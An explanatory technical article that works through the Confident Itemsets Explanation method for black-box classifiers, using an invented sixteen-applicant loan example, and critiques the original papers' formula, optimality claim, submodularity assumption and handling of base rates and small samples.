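# Confident itemsets as explanations of classifiers, and whether they capture decision boundaries

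## Itemsets, confidence and the explanation of classifiers

A confident itemset is a combination of feature values that a trained classifier nearly always assigns to the same class. If a bank's classifier sorts loan applicants into "safe" and "risky", and labels almost every applicant with a missed payment as risky, then "has missed a payment" is a confident itemset for the risky class. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, proposed explaining complicated classifiers with these itemsets and named their method Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE). Their argument for it concerns decision boundaries, the places where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The method applies itemsets and confidence, both concepts from data mining, to a problem in explainable artificial intelligence.

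### Explaining a classifier after training

A classifier takes an instance, such as one applicant's record, and returns a class label. People can read some classifiers directly, such as a short decision tree, but not a random forest of 500 trees or a large neural network. Here, a black-box classifier is a trained model whose predicted labels an observer can collect but whose inner workings the explanation does not use. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc explanation, which tries, after training, to recover the reasons for the predictions.

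Pastor retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. Specialists caught the error because the model was readable. With a black box, they would have had to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

Such explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant was labelled "risky". A class-wise explanation covers all predictions of one class, and a global explanation covers the whole model. A global explanation of a complex model can be too long to follow or too simple to match the model. A local explanation can be short and accurate but useless for the next applicant. CIE produces local and class-wise explanations.

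### Items and itemsets

An item is one condition on one feature. Moradi and Samwald write each item as a triple of feature, operator and value. In one of their examples, a record with the work class "private" yields the item "workclass = private". The record comes from the Adult dataset, which holds demographic records of more than 48,000 people and is a standard test for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year.

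The user must first divide numerical features into ranges. In the same example, the ranges for weekly working hours are up to 15, 16–30, 31–45, 46–60, 61–75, and 76 or more, so a person who works 60 hours gets the item "hours-per-week in 46 to 60". This makes 46 and 60 hours equivalent but keeps 45 and 46 distinct. Text is simpler to convert because every word is an item. A question about the fastest commercial automobile becomes a set containing "what", "is", "the", "fastest", "commercial", "automobile" and the question's other words, without their order.

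An itemset is a set of items that must all hold, so it is a conjunction. For example, "no job and no home" applies only to people who lack both.

### The measures, on sixteen applicants

The following table uses invented data. For each of sixteen loan applicants, it lists three yes-or-no features, the label a black-box classifier gave the applicant, and what later happened to the loan.

| Applicant | Job | Owns home | Missed payment | Classifier's label | What happened |
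|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | safe | repaid |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | safe | repaid |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | safe | repaid |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | safe | repaid |
| 5 | yes | no | no | safe | repaid |
| 6 | yes | no | no | safe | not repaid |
| 7 | yes | no | no | safe | repaid |
| 8 | yes | no | no | safe | repaid |
| 9 | no | yes | no | safe | repaid |
| 10 | no | yes | no | safe | not repaid |
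| 11 | no | no | no | risky | not repaid |
| 12 | no | no | no | risky | not repaid |
| 13 | no | no | no | risky | repaid |
| 14 | yes | yes | yes | risky | repaid |
| 15 | yes | no | yes | risky | repaid |
| 16 | no | no | yes | risky | not repaid |

The base rate of a class is the share of all instances that the classifier assigns to it: 6/16, or 0.375, for risky and 10/16, or 0.625, for safe. The support of an itemset is the share of instances in which it holds. "Missed payment = yes" holds for three applicants, so its overall support is 3/16. Support within a class uses only the instances that the classifier put there: three of the six risky applicants had missed a payment, which gives a class support of 0.5. (Older work on association rules also speaks of the support of a rule, and there the count includes only instances with both the itemset and the class.)

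Confidence is the central measure. Among the instances in which the itemset holds, it is the share that the classifier assigns to the class in question:

confidence(itemset, class) = count(itemset and class) / count(itemset)

*LoRMIkA* (Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine, 2019) lists strength and precision as other names for confidence. Lift is confidence divided by the base rate of the class. A lift of 1 means that the itemset and the class are unrelated. A lift above 1 means that they occur together more often than expected by chance, and a lift below 1 means that they do so less often.

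| Itemset | Class | Overall support | Class support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment = yes | risky | 3/16 = 0.19 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2.67 |
| job = no | risky | 6/16 = 0.38 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1.78 |
| owns home = no | risky | 9/16 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 1.48 |
| job = no, owns home = no | risky | 4/16 = 0.25 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2.67 |
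| missed payment = no | safe | 13/16 = 0.81 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 1.23 |
| job = yes, missed payment = no | safe | 8/16 = 0.50 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1.60 |

A confident itemset is one whose confidence reaches a threshold the user picks. At a threshold of 0.7, four of these six qualify. CIE adds a further condition on the parts of an itemset.

All these figures are computed from the classifier's labels. The rule "missed payment, therefore risky" has a confidence of 1.00 because the classifier labelled all three applicants with a missed payment risky. Only one of the three failed to repay, so the same ratio computed from the last column of the first table would be 0.33. An explanation of the classifier ought to contain the rule because it accurately describes the classifier, even though it describes borrowers poorly. For the same reason, a good explanation reproduces any prejudice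 the classifier has picked up.

Coverage is the share of instances to which an itemset, or at least one itemset of a set, applies. For a single itemset, it equals the overall support. The two itemsets "missed payment = yes" and "job = no, owns home = no" together cover six applicants, with applicant 16, who satisfies both, counted once. These six make up 6/16 of the table and all of the risky class.

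Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same label as the classifier. The explanation "risky if there is a missed payment, otherwise safe" matches the classifier on 13 of the 16 applicants, a fidelity of 0.81. Its accuracy, which is how often it matches the actual outcome, is only 10/16. Adding "risky if there is neither a job nor a home" raises the fidelity to 16/16. A predictor that answers "safe" for everybody has a fidelity of 10/16, so a fidelity figure means little without the base rates.

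The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to it, whether or not any recorded instance has those values. Three yes-or-no features allow eight inputs, and the table contains seven. The missing input is an applicant with a home and a missed payment but no job, so the table doesn't show which region that input belongs to. The decision boundary runs where the label changes. Applicants 1 and 14 differ only in the missed payment, and applicants 5 and 11 differ only in the job, but the label changes within each pair, so the boundary runs between the two applicants. With numerical features such as income and debt, the boundary becomes a line, a curve or, in more dimensions, a surface.

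### Linear explanations, decision sets and rule lists

The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for explaining the predictions of any classifier. To explain one instance, LIME generates many perturbed copies of it, obtains the classifier's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, of the form

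g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where each z can stand for whether a copy keeps the original value of a feature. Only a few weights w may differ from zero, which keeps the result short, and the features with large weights are the explanation. For text, perturbing means deleting words and watching the predicted probabilities. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest that told newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 92.4% accuracy; LIME exposed a quirk of the dataset that made the task far easier than it would be elsewhere. The sampling has a cost, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues, because it adds uncertainty to the explanation itself. Perturbation can also leave the data behind. A copy of applicant 14 without the job has exactly the combination of values that no applicant in the table has, and LIME may fit its weights to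 the classifier's answer there.

Decision sets use rules instead of weights. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines a decision set as an unordered collection of if-then rules, each pairing an itemset with a class. One of the paper's medical examples assigns the class "lung cancer" to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. An instance that satisfies exactly one itemset gets that rule's class. If it satisfies none, it gets a default label, and if it satisfies several, a tie-breaking function decides. In the paper's experiments, 14% to 22% of instances needed the default label or the tie-breaking function. The learning procedure rewards accuracy, short rules, few rules and little overlap between them. The rules "if missed payment then risky" and "if no job and no home then risky", with "safe" as the default, would form a decision set that matches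 the classifier on all sixteen applicants.

In a rule list, also called a decision list, the rules come in a fixed order, joined by "else". For the same applicants, one could write: if missed payment, then risky; else if job, then safe; else if owns home, then safe; else risky. This list also matches the classifier perfectly, but a reader cannot interpret a later rule on its own, because it applies only when the conditions of all earlier rules are false. The further down the list a rule is, the more of these unstated conditions it has. "If job, then safe" has a confidence of 0.80 over the whole table, because two of the ten applicants with jobs had missed payments. In the list, it is right for all eight applicants it applies to, since the first rule has already removed those two.

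### From shopping baskets to explanations

Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) introduced confidence in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* as a measure for finding regularities in supermarket sales records. In their opening example, 90% of the purchases that include bread and butter also include milk, so the rule has a confidence of 90%. They distinguished confidence from support, which they tied to statistical significance and to business sense, since a shop has little use for a rule that covers only a few customers. Their algorithm first collected all itemsets above a minimum support and then computed confidences.

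Five years later, Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998), in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*, restricted the right-hand side of the rules to a class label and built a classifier, CBA, from those rules. In their worked example, three of ten cases contain an itemset and two of those three belong to the class, so the confidence is 66.7%. CBA is a rule list learned from the true labels. It sorts its rules by confidence, breaks ties by support, keeps each rule that correctly classifies at least one training case not covered by the rules already kept, and ends with a default class.

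This machinery can explain a black box if the true labels are replaced with the black box's predictions. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) fitted decision sets to a black-box classifier, with fidelity to it as one goal. Their later method, MUSE (2019), uses compact decision sets to describe a black box's behaviour in well-defined regions of the feature space. Rajapaksha and colleagues mined association rules from a classifier's predictions in the neighbourhood of one instance.

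Methods continued to start from frequent itemsets because doing so reduces computation. Adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support, so once a set is too rare, a program can skip every extension of it. Confidence doesn't allow this shortcut because it can rise when an item is added. For example, "job = no" and "owns home = no" have confidences of 0.67 and 0.56 for the risky class, and their conjunction has a confidence of 1.00. However, Rajapaksha and colleagues cite the vodka and caviar problem, in which a search based on support misses a strong association between rare items because few records contain them. On the loan table, a minimum support of 0.25 would discard "missed payment = yes", which always leads to the label risky, and keep "missed payment = no", which is true of nearly everyone and only weakly associated with the label safe.

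This is Moradi and Samwald's main argument against decision sets. They add that decision sets avoid overlapping rules and so hide the regions where a classifier's behaviour is ambiguous, and they criticise LIME for relying on feature values that may never occur together in real data. They also point out that frequent words seldom separate one class of text from another. When they mined the predictions of a neural network that sorts questions by topic, the drug name "ribavirin" had a confidence of 1.0 for the class of questions about substances, though it occurred in only about 3% of the questions assigned to that class. Such correlations, they write, "appear less frequently but accurately represent decision boundaries of the model", and a method that considers only frequent values misses them.

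## How the Confident Itemsets Explanation method works

CIE starts from a dataset and the classifier's label for each instance. Unlike LIME, it makes no further queries to the classifier. The user sets the ranges for numerical features, a minimum confidence called min_conf, and the maximum number of items per itemset. CIE then mines a collection of confident itemsets for each class. It explains a single prediction by taking a vote among the matching itemsets, and a whole class by selecting a small subset of that class's collection.

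### Mining, one level at a time

The program first groups the instances by predicted class, so all questions the classifier labelled as asking about a substance form one group. Moradi and Samwald call this dividing the decision space into subspaces, but each group contains only recorded instances.

For each class, the program lists every item that occurs somewhere in the group and computes its confidence over the whole dataset. Items that reach min_conf are the confident 1-itemsets. The program then joins these into pairs, joins pairs that share one item into triples, and so on. In general, it joins two itemsets of K − 1 items if they have K − 2 items in common. It keeps the resulting K-itemset if its confidence reaches min_conf and every one of its subsets is also confident. The process ends when a level adds nothing new or when K reaches the user's maximum. (The pseudo-code prints this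 stopping rule as the condition for continuing, an evident slip that the paper's prose corrects.)

The subset condition lets CIE search level by level, as programs that find frequent itemsets do. But confidence, unlike support, can rise when an item is added, so CIE misses some confident itemsets.

On the sixteen loan applicants, with min_conf at 0.5, the procedure finds seven itemsets for each class:

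| Items | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payment (1.00); no job (0.67); no home (0.56) | home (0.86); job (0.80); no missed payment (0.77) |
| 2 | no job, no home (1.00); no job, missed payment (1.00); no home, missed payment (1.00) | job, no missed payment (1.00); home, no missed payment (1.00); job, home (0.80) |
| 3 | no job, no home, missed payment (1.00) | job, home, no missed payment (1.00) |

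With min_conf at 0.7, "no job" and "no home" both fail at the first level, so the program never combines them, even though the combination has a confidence of 1.00.

### Explaining one prediction by a vote

To explain a prediction, CIE collects all confident itemsets, of whichever class, whose items all hold in the instance. It then adds up their confidences class by class:

score(instance, class) = sum of confidence(itemset, class) over the matching itemsets of that class

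CIE predicts the class with the highest score, and this prediction is used to measure its fidelity. The user sees the matching itemsets with their confidences, including those that favoured another class. Moradi and Samwald (2020) later applied CIE to medical text in *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction*. They broke ties in favour of the more frequent class and assigned the most frequent class to any instance that no itemset matched.

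One of the paper's examples is the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?" from TREC, a collection of more than 6,000 questions in 50 classes. The classifier, a neural network for text, correctly assigned the question to LOC:other, the class for miscellaneous locations. With min_conf at 0.6, four itemsets match:

| Itemset | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| where | LOC:other | 0.888 |
| stadium | LOC:other | 0.666 |
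| where, stadium | LOC:other | 1.0 |
| mile | NUM:count | 0.666 |

LOC:other gets 0.888 + 0.666 + 1.0, which the paper gives as 2.555, presumably from the unrounded fractions 8/9 and 2/3. NUM:count, the class for questions about quantities, gets 0.666. CIE therefore selects LOC:other, which matches the classifier's prediction.

The score of 2.555 counts the words "where" and "stadium" twice, once each on their own and once as a pair. The repetition doesn't change the result in this example, since the two single words add up to 1.554 and would have won without the pair. But it occurs whenever a matching itemset has more than one item. If an itemset of k items matches an instance, all of its 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets also match, and the subset condition ensures that they are all in the collection. A confident pair therefore adds three confidences to the score, and a confident triple adds seven.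 With min_conf at 0.7, a matching pair contributes at least 2.1, more than any single item can, because no confidence exceeds 1.

Adding up confidences can produce a different label from the classifier's, as it does for applicant 14 in the loan table, who has a job, a home and a missed payment. The classifier labels this applicant "risky", as it does everyone with a missed payment. The only matching itemset for risky is "missed payment", with a confidence of 1.00. For safe, "job", "home" and "job, home" match, and their confidences add up to 0.80 + 0.86 + 0.80 = 2.46. CIE therefore predicts "safe", even though these three itemsets overlap and each is less reliable than "missed payment", which is never wrong in the data. CIE's prediction matches the classifier's label for the other fifteen applicants.

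The scores are also not probabilities. An itemset's confidences add up to 1 across all classes, but min_conf removes the smaller ones before the vote. If min_conf is above 0.5, an itemset can count for only one class. "Mile" adds 0.666 to NUM:count, and CIE ignores the third of the questions with that word that belong to other classes.

Another TREC question asks which singer had "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain" as a theme song. The correct class is person, but the classifier predicted mountain. CIE also selected mountain, because the word "mountain" scored 0.666 for that class, while "when" scored 0.661 for the date class. The explanation shows which word probably caused the misclassification, so it is useful for finding errors. Moradi and Samwald also consider it an advantage that users can see a competing class and judge how ambiguous the case was. But the margin here is only 0.005,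 and a slightly different sample of questions could have reversed CIE's answer.

### The printed formula is lift

The paper defines the confidence of an itemset within a class as P(itemset | class) / P(itemset). This is not ordinary confidence. Let N be the number of all instances, and write n(I), n(C) and n(I, C) for the number of instances with the itemset, in the class, and with both. Then

P(I | C) / P(I) = [n(I, C) / n(C)] / [n(I) / N] = [n(I, C) / n(I)] × [N / n(C)]

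The printed formula is lift, because the first bracket on the right is ordinary confidence and the second is one divided by the base rate of the class.

Lift would make the threshold almost useless. If one averages the lift of an itemset over all classes and weights each class by its base rate, the result is always 1:

sum over classes of P(C) × P(I | C) / P(I) = P(I) / P(I) = 1

Every itemset in the data therefore has a lift of at least 1 for some class. The thresholds in the papers lie between 0.5 and 0.8, so every item would pass for at least one class. In the loan table, with a threshold of 0.7, "no home" would qualify for risky with a lift of 1.48 and also for safe with a lift of 0.71, even though the classifier labelled only four of the nine applicants without a home as safe.

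The values in the paper's examples, none of which exceeds 1, also fit only ordinary confidence. For the class of questions about substances, "liquid" has a value of 0.8 and "ribavirin" has 1.0. If these were lifts, "liquid" would be rarer in substance questions than in questions generally, and "ribavirin" would have no connection with the class. With 50 classes, a word that occurs only in the questions of an average-sized class would have a lift of about 50.

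The printed formula lacks a factor P(C) in the numerator. With it, Bayes' theorem gives P(I | C) × P(C) / P(I) = P(C | I), which is ordinary confidence. The paper on disease-treatment extraction and *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) omit the same factor. The examples suggest that the authors computed the right quantity, but a programmer who followed the printed formula would build a different method, one that uses lift instead of confidence. Lift can be as high as one divided by the class's base rate, so itemsets for rare classes would carry more weight in the vote. On the loan data, an itemset that is never wrong would count 2.67 for risky and 1.60 for safe.

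### Selecting itemsets for a whole class

A class can have hundreds of confident itemsets, too many for anyone to read. For a class-wise explanation, CIE searches the collection for a subset that does well on six measures:

| Measure | What it counts for a class | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | share of the classifier's instances of the class that CIE also assigns to it | high |
| Size | itemsets in the explanation | low |
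| NumItems | items, summed over all itemsets | low |
| MaxLength | items in the longest itemset | low |
| ItemsetOverlap | pairs of itemsets with at least one item in common | low |
| Coverage | the classifier's instances of the class that at least one itemset matches | high |

For the four measures that should be low, CIE subtracts the value from an upper bound, so that a higher result is always better. It then multiplies each of the six results by a weight and adds the products. CIE chooses the weights by cross-validation, comparing the results of several combinations on held-out data. The user sets upper limits on Size, NumItems and MaxLength.

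On the loan data, the seven risky itemsets contain 12 items in total, the longest has three items, and 15 of the 21 pairs of itemsets share an item. A reader would prefer the two itemsets "missed payment" and "no job, no home", which together cover the same six applicants with only three items and no overlap.

Their fidelity depends on which itemsets the safe class keeps. If it keeps all seven, applicant 14 is still classified as safe, and fidelity for the risky class is 5/6. If it keeps only "job, no missed payment" and "home, no missed payment", applicant 14 gets no votes for safe, and fidelity rises to 6/6. Selecting itemsets can therefore correct a mistake caused by double counting. But CIE optimises each class separately, and the formula for fidelity doesn't specify which itemsets the other classes have during the search.

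The fidelity measure also covers only instances that the classifier put in the class. If a risky itemset wins the vote for an applicant whom the classifier labelled safe, the error lowers fidelity for the safe class but not for the risky class. Within a single search, adding itemsets can therefore never reduce fidelity, and only min_conf and the size terms keep the explanation from applying to too many instances outside the class.

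Fidelity and coverage are also on different scales, since fidelity is a share between 0 and 1 and coverage is a count of instances. In a class of 1,000 instances, covering one more instance adds 1 to coverage, while labelling one more correctly adds only 0.001 to fidelity. With equal weights, coverage would dominate fidelity, so the result depends heavily on the cross-validation.

CIE's overlap term counts itemsets that share an item, whereas the one in BETA, the 2017 decision-set method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, counts instances that satisfy two rules at once. CIE therefore penalises keeping "where" together with "where, stadium", which limits double counting, but it allows itemsets with no items in common to cover the same instances. This suits Moradi and Samwald's aim of showing where a classifier's behaviour is ambiguous.

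### Local search and its guarantee

With n itemsets in a collection there are 2ⁿ possible explanations, too many to check one by one. CIE uses a local search that Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*, developed for a broad class of such problems. It goes as follows:

1. Start with the single itemset that has the highest objective value.
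2. Delete an itemset, or bring in a new one and remove up to k others, where k is the number of limits. Make the change only if the result respects the limits and multiplies the objective by at least 1 + δ/n⁴, where δ is a small constant.
3. When no such change remains, set the current subset aside and repeat the search on the itemsets outside it.
4. After k + 1 rounds, return the best subset found.

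CIE has three limits, so there are four rounds. The minimum improvement in step 2 prevents the search from taking exponentially many tiny steps. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow an exchange that removes nothing, which lets a subset grow. The pseudo-code for BETA and CIE omits this option. A program that followed it literally would exchange one itemset for another and never add a second. CIE's actual program must do something else, because the experiments use up to 50 itemsets per class.

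Moradi and Samwald write that this procedure "guarantees an optimal solution". Lee and colleagues prove much less. They show that, for k constraints of a certain kind, the result reaches at least

1 / ((1 + ε)(k + 2 + 1/k))

of the optimum, where ε is a small positive number. For k = 3, this is just under 3/16, or about 19%. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the guarantee for BETA correctly as an approximation, of about one fifth. *Constrained Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization* (2010) also lists the work of Lee and colleagues under approximation algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite a further result that rules out a practical guarantee of optimality for the general problem: even without any limits, no algorithm can guarantee more than half of the optimum unless it evaluates the objective exponentially often.

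A guarantee of 19% would mean very little for CIE, because the objective rewards brevity and an explanation with no itemsets gets the maximum score for brevity. Suppose all six weights are 1 and the upper bounds for the risky class are the values for its full collection: 7 itemsets, 12 items, a longest itemset of 3, and 15 overlapping pairs. An empty explanation then scores 7 + 12 + 3 + 15 = 37. No explanation can score more than 44, because fidelity adds at most 1 and coverage at most 6. The empty explanation therefore reaches at least 84% of the optimum.

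The 19% guarantee also has conditions that CIE doesn't meet. One is that the limits must be matroid constraints. In a matroid, every subset of a permitted set is permitted, and whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to give another permitted set. A limit on the number of itemsets meets this condition, but a limit on the total number of items doesn't. For example, a limit of three items permits a set containing one itemset of three items, and also a set containing two itemsets of one item each. The first set has fewer itemsets than the second, but adding either itemset from the second would bring its total to four items. Lee and colleagues call this kind of limit a knapsack constraint and use a different algorithm for it, which guarantees just under one fifth of the optimum.

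### Whether the objective is submodular

The guarantee also requires an objective that is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: an itemset must add at least as much to a small explanation as to a larger one that contains the small one. In symbols, for any two sets S and T,

f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T)

Moradi and Samwald state that earlier work has proved this property for their objective, citing Lee and colleagues and *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MUSE. But Lee and colleagues assume that the function they are given is submodular, and they prove nothing about explanations of classifiers.

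CIE's fidelity term breaks the inequality because its labels come from summed votes. Suppose that the classifier assigns an instance to class C, that two itemsets A and B for C match it with a confidence of 0.7 each, and that a rival class has a total score of 1.0. With A alone, the rival wins by 1.0 to 0.7, and the same happens with B alone. With both, C wins by 1.4 to 1.0. Counting correctly labelled instances gives

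f({A, B}) + f(∅) = 1 + 0, but f({A}) + f({B}) = 0 + 0

B adds nothing to an empty explanation and a whole instance to one that contains A, so its returns increase.

The coverage term in the objective could offset this jump in fidelity if its weight is large enough, but only when the explanation does not already cover the instance. Coverage has diminishing returns because A and B each cover the instance alone, so the second adds nothing. Now suppose the rival's score is 1.5, A is already in the explanation, and A, B and a third itemset D each have a confidence of 0.7. Adding B or D alone brings the score to 1.4, which is below the rival's, but adding both brings it to 2.1, which is above it. Coverage of the instance stays the same throughout, so it cannot offset the jump.

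BETA avoids this problem by measuring fidelity rule by rule. For each rule, it counts the matching instances that the black box labeled differently from the rule, then adds up these errors over all rules. A given rule adds the same number of errors whichever rules are already there, so the term satisfies the inequality with equality. CIE's measure is closer to what a user wants to know, which is whether the final answer agrees with the classifier, but the proof for BETA doesn't apply to it.

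The MaxLength term fails too. Adding the first pair to an explanation raises the maximum length from 0 to 2, so the explanation loses two points. Adding a second pair loses none, because the maximum is already 2. An itemset can therefore be worth more in a larger explanation than in a smaller one. BETA uses the maximum length only as a limit, whereas CIE also includes it in the objective.

CIE's search is a heuristic without a proven guarantee. It stops when no single deletion or exchange improves the explanation by the required factor. The resulting explanation can still be good, but its quality has to be measured.

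### BioCIE and medical concepts

For biomedical text, Moradi and Samwald developed BioCIE, a version of the method that uses concepts instead of words as items and is otherwise unchanged. The concepts come from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 100 biomedical vocabularies. A program called MetaMap matches phrases in the text to these concepts. From a sentence about chemotherapy "for patients with brain metastases from nsclc", it extracts concepts including "Chemotherapy", "Metastatic malignant neoplasm to brain" and "Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma".

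In BioCIE, a multi-word phrase becomes a single item, and an abbreviation becomes the same item as its full name. This helps with mining because different wordings add to one count. BioCIE then mines the concepts, sums the confidences of matching itemsets, and selects class-wise explanations with the same six measures as CIE.

For example, one passage in BioText, a dataset of short passages about diseases and treatments, describes a trial that compared the antibiotic roxithromycin with a placebo. The classifier labeled it as mentioning only a treatment. BioCIE's explanation consists of "Roxithromycin 150 MG" with a confidence of 1.0, "Placebos" with 0.81, and the pair with 1.0. The pair adds another full point to the score but no new information, because a classifier that gives one class to every passage with roxithromycin also gives that class to every passage with both roxithromycin and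 a placebo.

The classifiers in these experiments read the original text, not concepts, and they may react differently to "nsclc" and "non-small cell lung cancer". BioCIE treats the two as one item, so it can't reveal such a difference. BioCIE is meant to show which relations a classifier has learned, including wrong ones, but it can show only relations that its concepts can express.

The paper on disease-treatment extraction uses the same concepts but simplifies the class-wise explanation by taking the top N confident itemsets of a class and skipping the optimisation. The authors set min_conf to 0.7 because this gave the best balance between fidelity and length. In one example, a sentence describes patients who had a brain scan, intelligence tests and other assessments before therapy with methylphenidate, and the classifier again chose the class for passages that mention only a treatment.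 The explanation lists the brain scan and the intelligence tests with confidences of 1.0, a behaviour checklist with 0.84 and a neurological examination with 0.72, but not methylphenidate, the only treatment in the sentence. The classifier may associate diagnostic tests with this class, or the tests may merely occur in passages that it recognised by other words, and CIE's confidences would be the same in both cases.

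## What confidence measures and what it leaves out

CIE chooses itemsets by their confidence, on the premise that feature values with high confidence are the ones that matter to the classifier. Because confidence is only a ratio of two counts, it can be high for a value that the classifier ignores and low for one that decides the outcome in combination with another. It also doesn't show how common the class is or how many instances the ratio is based on. Data mining has methods that address most of these problems, but CIE doesn't use them.

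### Base rates

Moradi and Samwald show CIE's explanation for a person in the Adult dataset with a capital gain of $15,024. The person earned more than $50,000, but the neural network classifier predicted an income of up to $50,000. CIE chose the same class as the classifier, by a score of 3.099 to 1.161. One of the four items behind the higher score is "native-country = United-States", which has a confidence of 0.755 for the lower income class.

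That looks like evidence until one compares it with the base rate. The documentation from UCI, the University of California, Irvine, whose repository hosts the dataset, gives the share of records with an income of up to $50,000 as 76.07%. This figure concerns true incomes, however. The proper comparison is with the share of records that the classifier put in the lower class, which the paper doesn't report. One can estimate it from other published numbers, because

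base rate = confidence × overall support / class support

For the item "sex = Female", the paper gives a confidence of 0.891 and a class support of 0.386. The data company YData profiled 32,561 of the records and counted 10,771 women, an overall support of 0.331. The base rate of the class is then 0.891 × 0.331 / 0.386, or 0.76. The items for private employment and service occupations also give 0.76. This estimate assumes that the records Moradi and Samwald used have about the same make-up as those YData profiled.

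The same calculation exposes an error in the paper. Its list of confident itemsets for the lower class gives "no capital gain" a confidence of 0.958 and a class support of 0.794, and "no capital loss" 0.970 and 0.774. Since 91.7% of the records have no capital gain and 95.3% have no capital loss, these values imply impossible base rates of 1.11 and 1.19. Swapping the two columns gives a base rate of 0.76 for both items. The paper's explanations of single predictions also use 0.794 and 0.774 as the confidences, so the list almost certainly has the columns swapped for these two items.

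With the corrected values and a base rate of 0.76, the items compare as follows:

| Item | Overall support | Confidence for ≤$50K | Lift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| native country United States | 0.896 | 0.755 | 0.99 | −0.004 |
| no capital loss | 0.953 | 0.774 | 1.02 | 0.013 |
| private employment | 0.697 | 0.783 | 1.03 | 0.016 |
| no capital gain | 0.917 | 0.794 | 1.04 | 0.031 |
| female | 0.331 | 0.891 | 1.17 | 0.043 |
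| service occupation | 0.101 | 0.958 | 1.26 | 0.020 |

The lift of "United States" is just below 1, so the item is very weak evidence against the class it supports in CIE's vote. Its confidence would still be 0.73 even if the classifier had put every record without the item in the lower class. At a min_conf of 0.7, CIE would therefore accept the item however the classifier treated nationality.

A single threshold is also much stricter for one class than for the other. At the min_conf of 0.5 in this example, an item needs a lift of 0.66 to count for the lower income class but 2.1 to count for the higher one. The problem mostly affects data with a dominant class. In TREC, the average class has a base rate of only 2%, so a word with a confidence of 0.7 for such a class has a lift of 35.

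Lift is the obvious remedy. Another is leverage, which Rajapaksha and colleagues define as the share of instances with both the itemset and the class, minus the share one would expect if the two were unrelated. This is the same as

leverage = overall support × (confidence − base rate)

Lift favours strong associations even if they are rare, whereas leverage favours those that affect many instances. In the table, service occupations have the highest lift, but "female" has the highest leverage. Rajapaksha and colleagues call rules with high confidence "predictive" and rules with high lift or leverage "interesting". They argue that the most predictive rules aren't necessarily the best explanations.

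But replacing confidence with lift in CIE's vote would make it disagree with the classifier in some cases. For the person with the large capital gain, the lifts of the four items for the lower class add up to about 4.1. The lifts of the two items for the higher class, a capital gain of at least $1,001 and self-employment in an incorporated business, add up to about 4.8. The vote would go to the higher class, which is the person's true class but not the one the classifier predicted. When the vote uses confidence, items such as "United States" pull it towards the class that the classifier usually predicts. This can improve fidelity, but a reader who takes such an item as a reason for the prediction is misled.

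### Small samples

An itemset that holds for only one instance, such as one containing an applicant's account number, has a confidence of 1.0 for whatever class the classifier gave that instance. This value describes the recorded data exactly, but it is almost useless for predicting how the classifier will label the next instance with the same itemset.

A confidence interval (in the statistical sense) makes the difference visible. If an itemset holds for n instances and all of them belong to the class, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value p for which

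pⁿ = 0.025

The lower end of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval is 0.025 for one match out of one and 0.40 for four out of four. When every case matches, it takes eleven cases to raise the lower end above 0.7.

CIE sets no minimum support. In the paper's list for questions about substances, 15 of the 20 itemsets have a class support of 0.029, and the other five have 0.058 or 0.117. These values match one, two and four questions out of 34. If those counts are right, "charcoal", "sulfur" and the pair "charcoal, sulfur" all come from a single question, which produced three itemsets with a confidence of 1.0. Four of the printed confidences don't fit such small counts. For example, "liquid" has a confidence of 0.8 and "solid" has 0.78, which would take at least four and seven matching questions in the class, respectively, but both have a class support of 0.029. Moradi and Samwald may have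 computed confidence and class support on different parts of the data.

Irrelevant itemsets can easily reach high confidence when they are rare. With 50 equally common classes, if a word unrelated to the topic occurs in two questions, there is a 2% chance that both belong to the same class. Among 1,000 such words, about 20 would reach a confidence of 1.0. The risk is far greater when one class dominates. An irrelevant itemset that holds for four Adult records has a 33% chance (0.76⁴) of reaching 1.0 for the lower income class.

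Showing the support next to the confidence helps only if readers take it into account. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) compares two rules about films, one with 80% confidence and 10% support, the other with 90% confidence and 1% support. It warns that people give too much weight to confidence and too little to support, a bias that psychologists have found even in colleagues who know statistics. CIE's explanations of single predictions list only the confidences, so their readers can't take support into account.

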